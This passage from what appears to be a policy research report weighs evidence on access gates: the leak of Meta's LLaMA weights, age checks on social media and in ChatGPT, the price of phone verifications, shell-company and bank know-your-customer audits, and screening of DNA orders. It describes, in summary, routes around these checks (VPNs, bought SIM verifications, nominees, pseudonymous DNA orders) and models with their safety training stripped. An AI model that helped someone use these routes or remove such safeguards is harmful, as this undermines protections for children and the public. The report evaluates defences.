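A provider can't revoke access to model weights that someone has already downloaded. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Applicants filled in a form, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing link that anyone could use. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating.

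Meta's gate was stronger than a tick-box because its staff looked at who was applying. It failed because it relied on every recipient keeping a promise not to share the model. Suppose 1,000 people receive a model and each has only a 0.5% chance of passing it on. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A 0.5% leakage rate would be excellent for a hosted service, but it is close to useless here because a single leak can make the model available to everyone.

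*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), published in the same month LLaMA was released, called gates on downloadable systems "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because recipients can send the weights to others, but still regarded the gates as a barrier to sharing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that removing a model from the main hosting sites hinders many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find copies elsewhere.

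Developers have kept using such gates anyway. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that gated models, which include Meta's later Llama models, accounted for over 3.6% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. About two-thirds of those downloads required users only to accept conditions, and the rest also required them to share some information about themselves. In a recent example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers gated the download to record each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy. They released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute them, so a person who gets a copy from someone else may never see the policy.

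None of these studies counted how often people re-upload gated models without the gate, but repackaged models are widely downloaded. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other developers' models, mostly to make them run more efficiently, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A repackaged version of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. The study doesn't record whether that version kept Meta's gate.

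Licences give indirect evidence, because a developer who drops a model's restrictions has probably dropped its click-through too. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the developer dropped restrictive clauses and relicensed the result on permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that as people adapted models, licences also drifted from the restrictive terms of Llama and Google's Gemma towards permissive ones.

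Llama's gate has not kept the weights from people who want to remove the model's safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed models on Hugging Face whose safety training had been removed. Of the entries with an identifiable Western base model, 52% were based on Llama. Some of the people who modified Llama may have obtained an ungated copy, while others may have accepted Meta's conditions and ignored them.

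## How well do age gates keep minors out?

A twelve-year-old whose friends are all on Snapchat has more to gain by lying than the people in the oath experiments, who stood to make a few pence. When a service only asks for a birth date, very large numbers of children give a false one. Stronger checks stop some of them, but in Australia, which has the most detailed figures, children who still had an account most often said it was because the platform had never checked their age.

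### False birth dates

Ofcom has commissioned surveys of children's "user ages", meaning the ages platforms have on record for them. Advanced Television reported that in 2022, 47% of children aged 8 to 15 with a social media profile had a user age of 16 or over. Among children aged 8 to 17 with a profile, 32% had a user age of 18 or over, as did 23% of those aged 8 to 12.

Many of these children may never have claimed to be adults. If an eight-year-old says they are 13 in order to join a platform, their account will list them as 18 when they are actually 13. A single false age at sign-up can therefore get a child past every later age gate on the same account. The true share may be higher, because Ofcom's *Children's user ages 2024 wave 3 chart pack* describes the research as a minimum estimate of the number of children with inflated ages.

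The Australian regulator eSafety surveyed 1,049 children aged 8 to 12, below the main platforms' minimum age of 13, for *Behind the screen* (2025). Kidscreen's *Aussie kids are easily bypassing social media age limits* (2025) reported that 80% had used social media in 2024. Not all of them had lied about their age, since YouTube, the most popular service, allowed under-13s on a supervised family account. B&T's *80% of children aged 8-12 use social media* reported that 54% of the under-age children used a parent's or carer's account, while 36% had their own.

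eSafety's *Children and social media* found that 80% of children with accounts had help setting them up, mostly from parents or carers. Only 13% had lost an account in 2024 for being under 13. A gate that relies on a truthful birth date is unlikely to stop a child whose parent enters the date.

Every service in the report except Reddit asked for a date of birth at sign-up, but none checked it then, according to The Star's *Australian children able to bypass age limit set by social media platforms* (2025). Biometric Update's *Social media platforms could keep more Australian kids off* reported that Instagram and Facebook estimated age from a face only when somebody tried to change the age on their account, and TikTok only when somebody appealed against a ban. A child who lied at sign-up could therefore keep using an account without facing either check.

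Online shops have done no better. In a North Carolina study, teenagers ordered e-cigarettes from websites where they could enter false birth dates and tick boxes to misstate their age. Eighteen orders failed for unrelated reasons, such as faulty websites. Vendors rejected five of the remaining 80 because of the buyer's age, according to UNC's *Few online e-cigarette vendors block sales to minors, study finds*. About 94% of those 80 orders therefore went through, although state law required vendors to check buyers against public records. Couriers didn't catch the teenagers either, leaving 95% of the delivered orders at the door, Healio (2015) reported.

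A 2024 study suggests that delivery checks are still rare. UC San Diego's *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Fail to Comply with Regulations* reports that 16 people made a total of 156 attempts to order flavoured vapes. Couriers scanned the recipient's ID for only one of the 105 orders that arrived, according to *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Aren’t Consistently Obeying Laws Banning Sales to Minors*. The study measured how often anyone checked, which may differ from how often a minor would succeed.

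Shop assistants can see the customer, but they often fail to ask for ID either. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Study Reveals High Rate of Underage Tobacco Sales* (2025) reports that nearly half of underage attempts to buy tobacco in New Jersey between 2019 and 2022 ended in a sale. Sellers asked for ID in about 60% of attempts. Rutgers' *In New Jersey, Tobacco Sales to Underage Buyers Continue Despite Federal Legislation* reports that 15.3% of attempts still succeeded when sellers asked for ID, and 3.2% when they scanned it electronically. Sales after an ID check therefore made up only about 9% of all attempts (0.60 × 15.3%), so roughly four in five sales happened without the seller asking for ID. Shops with scanners may also be stricter in other ways, so the lower figure can't be attributed entirely to scanning.

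### How the stronger checks work

Services that want more than a birth date mostly choose between documents, faces and behaviour.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or similar ID live, or uploads an existing picture. Software reads the date of birth, looks for signs of tampering and works out whether the holder is old enough. Some services also require a selfie, as in the document-and-selfie checks described earlier. Without the selfie, passing the check shows only that the user has a picture of an adult's ID.

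In facial age estimation, the user looks into a camera instead of showing a document. The service finds the face and, in better systems, tests whether a live person is there. A model trained on faces of known ages then estimates the user's age. The service admits users whose estimated age is above its chosen threshold and either refuses the others or sends them to a different check.

In behavioural inference, a model estimates whether somebody is a minor from how they use their account, and sometimes from the language they use, without asking them for anything. It can catch a child who gave a false birth date months earlier, which a check at sign-up can't do. But the model needs some behaviour to analyse, so a child with a new account may use the service for some time before it can identify them.

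All of these checks can fail when someone tries to fool them. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, surveyed 154 adult websites in four European countries and tested the security of their age checks. They found weaknesses across the methods and in how websites had connected them, and some failed against cheap, widely accessible attacks. They concluded that most methods, including facial estimation and document-and-selfie checks, were largely ineffective in practice.

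That conclusion is about whether a way through exists, and the tests did not measure how many fourteen-year-olds would find it. A check that a determined teenager can beat may still keep out most nine-year-olds, and a regulator could reply that it only wants to stop children who arrive by accident. Lavermicocca and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that a check which makes millions of adults hand over sensitive data should achieve more, so the disagreement is partly about what the gate is for.

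### Why the threshold has to be higher than 18

Facial age estimation can fail even when nobody cheats, because some 17-year-olds look 20. Suppose an estimator is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so it typically misses by about 2.4 years. The table shows the share of people it would admit at each age. The three-year figure is invented, but any estimator faces the same trade-off between admitting minors and turning away adults.

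| True age | Admitted if the threshold is 18 | Admitted if it is 21 | Admitted if it is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

A service that estimates age from faces lets in more than a third of 17-year-olds if it sets the threshold at the legal age. Raising the threshold to 25 keeps out nearly all of them, but also turns away 95% of 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds. A service that uses the higher threshold therefore needs a second check for young adults, usually a document, which in effect only people who are clearly over 25 can skip.

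The margin also has to allow for estimators that are less accurate for some groups. If a model tends to overestimate the ages of people in one group by two years, it will tend to estimate that a 17-year-old from that group is 19, and a margin that works on average will be too small for that group.

A legal age of 16 makes the second check harder to design, because the young people in the margin are 16, 17 and 18, and many don't yet have a driving licence or a credit card. A platform that wants to keep these users has a commercial reason to set a narrow margin or none, which lets in more 15-year-olds.

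### Australia after the ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, had told companies in advance that self-declared age would not be enough. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the ban and again in March and April 2026. The fall in account ownership from 52.4% to 42.1%, mentioned earlier, comes from this survey.

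Despite that fall, about seven in ten of the children who had an account to begin with still had one at the follow-up. They made up 37% of all the children surveyed. Another 13% had lost or given up all their accounts, and 5% had an account only at the follow-up. Platforms had blocked more than 300,000 accounts by March on top of the 4.7 million mentioned earlier, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These totals are compatible with the survey because a child can have several accounts or open a new one.

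eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts why they had them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got around the check by some other method, such as somebody else's ID | 12.0% |
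| A parent helped them get around it | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Australia has not really tested stronger age checks on most of its children, since half of those with accounts said that at least one platform had not yet checked their age. eSafety likewise interprets the low figures for VPN use and parental help as a sign that children had little need for workarounds. Those figures could rise considerably if platforms start checking everyone.

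When platforms did check ages, the results were poor. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) reports a survey by the market research company Pureprofile in which only 31% of children had gone through a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16. That rate is high, though it relies on children's own accounts and includes many who were close to 16. The platforms' procedures probably made it worse. Some allowed repeated attempts and prompted children to take an age check even after they had given an age under 16, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. This gave children who had told the truth a chance to be classed as older.

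Use of the platforms fell by less than account ownership. The share of children who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell from 85.9% before the ban to 81.5% after it. One child in ten had lost all their accounts but kept using a platform without one. About three in five still used social media every day, with no significant change. Two other surveys also found that most children still had access. Pureprofile put the share at 78%, and Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reports a share above 85%.

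Children also appear to have spent more time elsewhere. The share using messaging services daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, with smaller increases in online gaming and in the use of Pinterest, which the ban didn't cover. Use also rose on some platforms that the ban did cover, such as Reddit (from 6.1% to 9.4%). Children did not report using AI chatbots significantly more often.

It is hard to tell how much of this is displacement because the law applied to the whole country at once, leaving the survey without a comparison group. eSafety also warns that some changes may be ordinary fluctuation. Early downloads of alternative apps were a poor guide to later downloads. Bluesky had 1,571 downloads in the first week of December but only 136 in the last two weeks, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance Update* (2026).

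Among children who had used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some parents may have assumed that the ban had worked.

The survey covers only the first few months, and stricter enforcement might produce different results. In August, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said that enforcement action against non-compliant platforms was likely (MLex, 2026). Courts were due to hear challenges to the rule in November (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026).

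### US laws and VPNs

Researchers can estimate a law's effect better when only some places adopt it. Louisiana began requiring age verification for pornography sites in January 2023, and 17 other states had followed by the time Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) wrote *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, an earlier version of the search study described above. They compared each state that had a law with a synthetic control, a mixture of states without one, weighted so that its past searches resembled those of the real state. They used the difference in searches after the law took effect as their estimate of its effect. They registered their design in advance, which limits the freedom to pick an analysis afterwards that favors a particular result.

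Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site had fallen by 51%, but searches for its largest noncompliant rival and for VPNs had risen. Looking only at the compliant site could therefore overstate the laws' success. An economist at the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, separately found that VPN searches jumped by 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed higher for about 20 weeks.

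Search data don't show whether people visited a site. Google also assigns searches to a state by network address, so people who use a VPN can disappear from the state's figures. Brown and colleagues avoided both problems by tracking the browsing of about 550,000 people whose home location they knew from other records. About 59% of the viewing time at sites that restricted access continued through VPNs.

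All of these people were adults, even though the laws were meant for minors. The study has two pieces of indirect evidence about teenagers, and they conflict. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their total viewing by less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But desktop viewing fell by more in households with children than in those without. If some of that viewing was by children on a family computer, the laws may have affected children more than they affected adults. Brown and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

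The 59% also shouldn't be read as the leakage rate of an age check because Pornhub, the largest site, mostly responded to the laws by blocking whole states. Adults there couldn't get in by showing a driving licence, so they had a reason to use a VPN that adults facing an ordinary age check wouldn't have. The study therefore measures how well a location block works on people willing to spend a few minutes getting around it.

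*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that banning VPNs to stop minors from evading age gates would severely restrict people's access to information and their anonymity, and points out that employees commonly use VPNs to reach their company's systems. Alternatively, a phone could verify its owner's age once and pass the result to every site, whatever network the phone is using. Brown and colleagues think this could reduce evasion by VPN, but it would not help with sites that ignore the result.

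In the UK, stronger duties to protect children came into force in July 2025. Four months later, the shares of children aged 8 to 17 who recalled using TikTok and Snapchat had risen to 60% and 50%, while the shares for Instagram, Facebook and Facebook Messenger had fallen, according to the Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 8-17-Year-Olds Recalled Use of Services in United Kingdom*. Use shifted between services rather than falling across all of them. The figures can't establish that the duties caused this shift, since children's tastes change anyway, and the UK did not ban under-16s from these platforms.

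### ChatGPT and other AI products

OpenAI began rolling out behavioural inference on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The model's inputs include the times of day when the account is used, the account's age and the age the user gave at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. If the model classifies the user as probably under 18, ChatGPT turns on protections that block material such as sexual roleplay and graphic violence. OpenAI can revise the prediction later. An adult who has used ChatGPT normally for months may therefore suddenly be moved to the teen version, but can verify their age to leave it, as OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains.

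OpenAI's age-classification model classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder, citing the same report, says about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If that rate held for all of them, the model would misclassify around 12 million minors. The error rate mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed the launch indefinitely.

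OpenAI's 12% error rate isn't directly comparable to the 94% for e-cigarette websites or the near-half for Australian face scans, because it covers minors in general, many of whom presumably gave their real age and had no reason to seem older. If adult mode offered something teenagers wanted, more of them would try to look like adults, and the error rate would probably go up. It is probably also higher for 17-year-olds than for 13-year-olds, for the same reason that face estimators are least accurate near their age threshold.

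OpenAI can make this error rarer by classifying more of the users it is unsure about as minors, but then it will put more adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults already complain of this and dislike having to give up personal information to correct the mistake. These complaints suggest why a company might hesitate to push the 12% much lower, though they don't measure the false rejection rate.

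A mistake by ChatGPT's age-prediction model does less harm than a mistake at a gate that shuts people out. An adult mistaken for a minor can still use a restricted ChatGPT, and a teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult version of a product they were allowed to use anyway. Anthropic has a harder task because it excludes minors from Claude altogether. It has users' own word and the app-store signal described earlier, but the signal doesn't cover a child who opens Claude in a browser unless the account has already been linked to it.

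### Which results apply to determined adults

The evidence on self-declared age also applies to adults' claims about their job or country, if anything more strongly. A form that accepts a child's false birth date will accept an adult's false answer just as easily, and the adult may have more to gain by lying. The finding that many gates fail because nobody checks should also apply, because it concerns how companies behave, whoever the user is.

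The VPN results apply best to regional restrictions, since Brown and colleagues studied adults getting around a location block. But those adults could easily switch to free substitutes. Someone who wants a particular AI model because no available rival is as good has less reason to switch and more reason to evade the block, so displacement might be lower than in the pornography studies and leakage higher.

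Malicious adults pass an age check because they are adults, so it doesn't matter for them how accurately a service can tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Success against minors is also weak evidence that document checks would work against adults. A 14-year-old finds a document check hard to pass partly because they have no adult ID and little money, whereas an adult who wants to hide their identity has real papers and can pay for someone else's.

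## How well do know-your-customer checks work against people who mean to pass them?

Banks, company-formation agents and DNA suppliers have checked their customers for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have tested those checks by posing as customers. The researchers seldom needed a forged passport, because many companies never asked for identification and some that did would have accepted it from the wrong person. Most platforms require phone verification, but anyone can buy it, often for a few cents.

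### The price of a phone number

Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell text-message verifications to people who want fake accounts. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied this market by building the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of vendors that sell phone numbers for verifying online accounts. The researchers identified 17 vendors and kept the ten with the most traffic. The index uses four of these at any one time and keeps the rest in reserve. It measures what vendors advertise, which doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large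 vendor but over 90% with another. Most of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms can block virtual numbers, but they struggle to tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 20,000, roughly the number of accounts that the relay network described earlier was running at once.

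| Country of the number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64,800 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5,200 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1,600 |

These are averages across platforms, so they are only a rough guide to what an account with any particular AI company would cost.

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. If that is right, ID checks by phone companies make text-message verification more effective for every platform that relies on it. But countries also differ in other ways that could affect prices.

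A buyer can also avoid the expensive countries, so an AI provider that accepts both Japanese and British numbers is protected only by the lower British price. Similarly, someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and post about American elections, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram, however, tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so influence campaigns there need local ones. Verifications for these two apps cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, compared with $0.10 for Instagram. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

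Governments have started to act against the vendors. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, though vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. Min's *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* reports that the Cambridge researchers believe SIM regulation and ID checks would raise the cost of fake accounts. A higher price would matter most to buyers who need thousands of accounts, since someone who wants a single account to do something harmful can afford one even at the Japanese price.

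### Forged papers and stand-ins

A document-and-selfie check costs more to get past than a text-message check, but the security tests of adult websites described earlier found it largely ineffective too. Websites that would prefer not to check anyone may choose weaker products than a bank would, so the result might not hold for the best systems.

Many shell companies, which have no real business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property, legally appoint a stand-in, or "nominee", as director or secretary. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) explains that a nominee may serve hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them. A bank can check the nominee's passport carefully and still not learn whose money it is holding.

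### Buying a company without showing a passport

Criminals use shell companies to hide their ownership of money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that authorities can find a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up shell companies collect identity documents from their customers.

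In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identities. The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company for reasons of tax, liability and confidentiality, and most asked what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the customers.

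Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of a government photo ID), and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Counting unanswered emails, about one in 12 approaches in the international sample produced an offer of an untraceable company, as did about one in 11 in a separate US sample.

A single company's gate would seem to work fairly well if it turned away 11 out of 12 unintended users, but a customer who wants a shell company can write to many firms. If each approach has an independent 8.4% chance of success, as in the international sample, 25 emails give an 89% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.916²⁵), and sending them might take an afternoon. How strict the average firm is therefore matters much less than whether any firm will sell without checking.

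The researchers also varied how suspicious the customer looked. The baseline consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. The "corruption" consultants came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. The "terrorism" consultants were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. The table shows the results for the international sample.

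| Firm's response | Baseline | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

Firms ignored the suspicious customers more often, but they didn't check them more carefully. Of the firms that answered, 34% asked the baseline consultants for certified ID, 33% asked the customers who looked like corruption risks, and 37% asked those who looked like terrorism risks. The customers who looked like corruption risks were also as likely as the baseline consultants to get an offer with no ID required.

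A firm's failure to reply is hard to interpret. The researchers later sent a harmless enquiry to the firms that had never replied, and over nine in ten ignored that too, so most of them were probably not screening anyone. But random assignment should have spread such firms evenly across the groups, so the 13-point gap in replies between the baseline and terrorism consultants suggests that some firms recognised a risk and chose not to answer.

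The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after governments had introduced many stricter rules on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches leading to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share leading to a demand for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so these changes may not mean that checking got worse, but the figures show no clear improvement.

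One of the main reforms in that decade was to create public registers of company owners. These relied on self-attestation, though the law required owners to declare themselves. The UK register included a "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was listed as "Heaven". Somebody at the registry could have caught that entry by reading it, but a false entry under an ordinary name would be much harder to spot.

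### Do banks look harder at risky customers?

Banks have more to lose than company-formation agents, because regulators supervise them closely and have fined some of them billions of dollars. Banks are supposed to follow a "risk-based approach", which means examining customers more carefully the riskier they look.

To test this, Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally set up companies in several countries and asked about 5,000 banks to open accounts for them. They approached each bank three times, at least three months apart. Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the baseline. Others came from places that FATF guidance would treat as risky: Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles for offshore secrecy, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. In some emails, the researchers also said that the owner wanted to keep his identity secret.

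Banks answered 22.7% of the 15,563 emails. They refused the Pakistani companies and the requests for secrecy more often than the baseline, but did not demand identification from either more often. They seemed to decide whether they wanted the customer and then follow the same procedure with everyone they accepted. The 116 scholars asked to predict the results expected much larger differences. The final published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), concludes that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all.

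Greed doesn't seem to explain this, because the companies' claimed turnover, whether $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, made no significant difference to how banks treated them. The researchers think that banks follow organisational scripts, which are standard procedures that staff apply to every applicant. It is easier to script a request for a passport than a judgement about whether a consultancy in Dhaka is a front for bribery.

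Staff probably find it harder to keep judging applicants carefully when few of them are malicious. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a company and 50 of them are malicious. If its staff catch 90% of the 50 and wrongly reject 2% of everyone else, they will turn away 45 malicious applicants and 1,999 honest ones. Because almost everyone who looks suspicious will be honest, the staff will hear many more complaints from honest applicants than thanks for stopping malicious ones.

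Checking for obvious warning signs may also stop the wrong people. A criminal can choose where to register a company, while an honest business in Pakistan usually can't. New Zealand was one of the two low-risk countries in the bank experiment, yet a New Zealand shell company leased the plane that Thai authorities found carrying North Korean weapons in 2009. Mexico's Sinaloa cartel also used New Zealand companies to launder cocaine profits. An AI provider that treated an applicant's country as a warning sign would have the same problem.

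In about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank did not say that these had to belong to the company's real owner, so a representative's passport would apparently have been enough.

These experiments measured what firms wrote in emails. A bank that sent a careless first reply might still have checked properly before opening an account, so the results don't measure how many improper applications would have been approved. There is some evidence that checks also fail later in the process. In 2011 the UK's financial regulator found that over half the banks it surveyed had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers, which some excused by saying the customers were "very nice".

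### Ordering dangerous DNA under a false name

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a problem similar to that of an AI provider with a powerful biology model. They sell a useful product to thousands of legitimate researchers, but a very small number of customers could use it to cause a catastrophe. *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with suppliers and other interested parties, found that companies usually compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and verify the customer's identity and connection to a trusted organisation. If either check raises a concern, the company follows up before deciding whether to ship.

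*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024), testimony to the US Senate, describes a test of these checks. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection to influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does not do laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped the DNA.

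The false customer succeeded 95% of the time, but the test did not measure identity checks alone. All the sales were legal, and some suppliers might have looked harder at a customer whose order the law restricted. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, a fuller account of the test published in January 2026, reports that several suppliers said they had detected controlled sequences in the orders but had shipped them because it was legal. Only one of the 36 asked for third-party evidence that the buyer was authorised, and that company still sent the influenza DNA without raising any concern about it.

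Several suppliers said that they couldn't ask for authorisation without losing customers to less cautious firms. Here, the prospect of such displacement deterred companies from checking at all. AI developers also compete for customers, so they may feel the same pressure.

The weakness dates back to at least 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and the address of a house in London, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. It then tried to make screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in mid-2025 overrode that requirement, leaving the policy's future uncertain.

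Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA now have clearer instructions for screening customers, though following them is voluntary. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules, from the US government, the UK government, the industry's main consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. Under all four, suppliers must verify every customer's identity and, for orders containing dangerous sequences, also verify that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for the product. Even for these orders, only the British and industry rules explicitly ask for a government-issued ID.

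A customer's purpose remains the hardest thing to check. When suppliers ask customers what they plan to do with a dangerous sequence, many write "research purposes". Longer answers don't always help, because a supplier's employee who knows one pathogen well may know little about another. Carter and colleagues suggest asking a biosafety officer at the customer's institution to approve the work, so that the supplier doesn't have to judge it. But some excellent laboratories have no formal approval process, and real university researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses. A supplier that applied the rules rigidly would turn some of these customers away.

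EBRC, a US research consortium, planned to test DNA suppliers' screening in 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes sending suppliers orders that vary in both the customer's attributes and the sequence's level of risk. The consortium could then find out how much the customer's identity affects a supplier's decision, which an experiment with a single false customer can't reveal.

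### Do records and higher costs make up for weak screening?

A defender of KYC could reply that these experiments measure only who gets in. Checks also create records that investigators can use after a crime, let a company ban a person instead of just an account, and make fraud more expensive. A gate that admits many criminals might still be worthwhile if it helps the police catch them later.

When a company-formation agent keeps a certified passport copy, the police have a starting point for an investigation. If the agent never collected one, the police may have nothing to request. One agent told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

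But a record helps investigators only if it leads to the right person. A nominee's passport leads to the nominee, and the name on the DNA orders would have led to nobody. Bans have a similar weakness, because a person banned under a false identity can return under another. Banning a stand-in achieves more, since the company can refuse that person's real identity next time and whoever hired them must find somebody new.

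Know-your-customer checks seem to raise the cost of getting an account, as the price gap between Japanese and British phone numbers suggests. Whether they raise it enough to deter a buyer depends on what the buyer stands to gain. A few dollars per account could make spam unprofitable for someone who earns pennies from each one, but could be a minor expense for a laboratory copying a frontier model.

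It is much harder to say how much illicit finance the checks prevent, because successful launderers don't report what they have moved. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote bleak assessments from FATF's leaders. David Lewis, then its executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate". Marcus Pleyer, then its president, said in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach", making sure that forms were correct without looking at the real risks. Both were criticising how banks apply the rules, not estimating how much money gets through. They also had reason to speak bluntly, since they wanted governments to do better.

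Several of the largest banks in Scandinavia took part in huge laundering schemes for years despite strict regulation, which suggests that customer checks often fail even where the rules are demanding. The checks may still deter some criminals, who never approach a bank because they expect it to ask questions, but an experiment that counts replies to emails can't detect them. The evidence suggests that decades of KYC have made laundering less convenient but haven't reliably kept launderers out.

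Customer records are probably less useful to an AI provider than to a bank. A launderer often needs to keep moving money for years, which gives investigators time to trace it. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may get what they need in a few sessions, and identifying them afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Competitors who need millions of exchanges are more like launderers in this respect.

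### What the better schemes have in common

The shell-company experiment found that firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about eight in the rich countries of the OECD. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that firms in OECD countries complied significantly less than those in tax havens or developing countries. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no firm in the first round offered a company without asking for identification.

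Regulation is the most likely explanation. International organisations had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their rules, and several countries that regulate company-formation agents had near-perfect records. The United States did not regulate them, and 41.5% of the agents who replied in the US sample asked for no identification. Cost can't be the main obstacle if poorer countries do better than rich ones. But countries' legal scores accounted for only about 17% of the variation in their firms' behaviour when Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the two in the first round.

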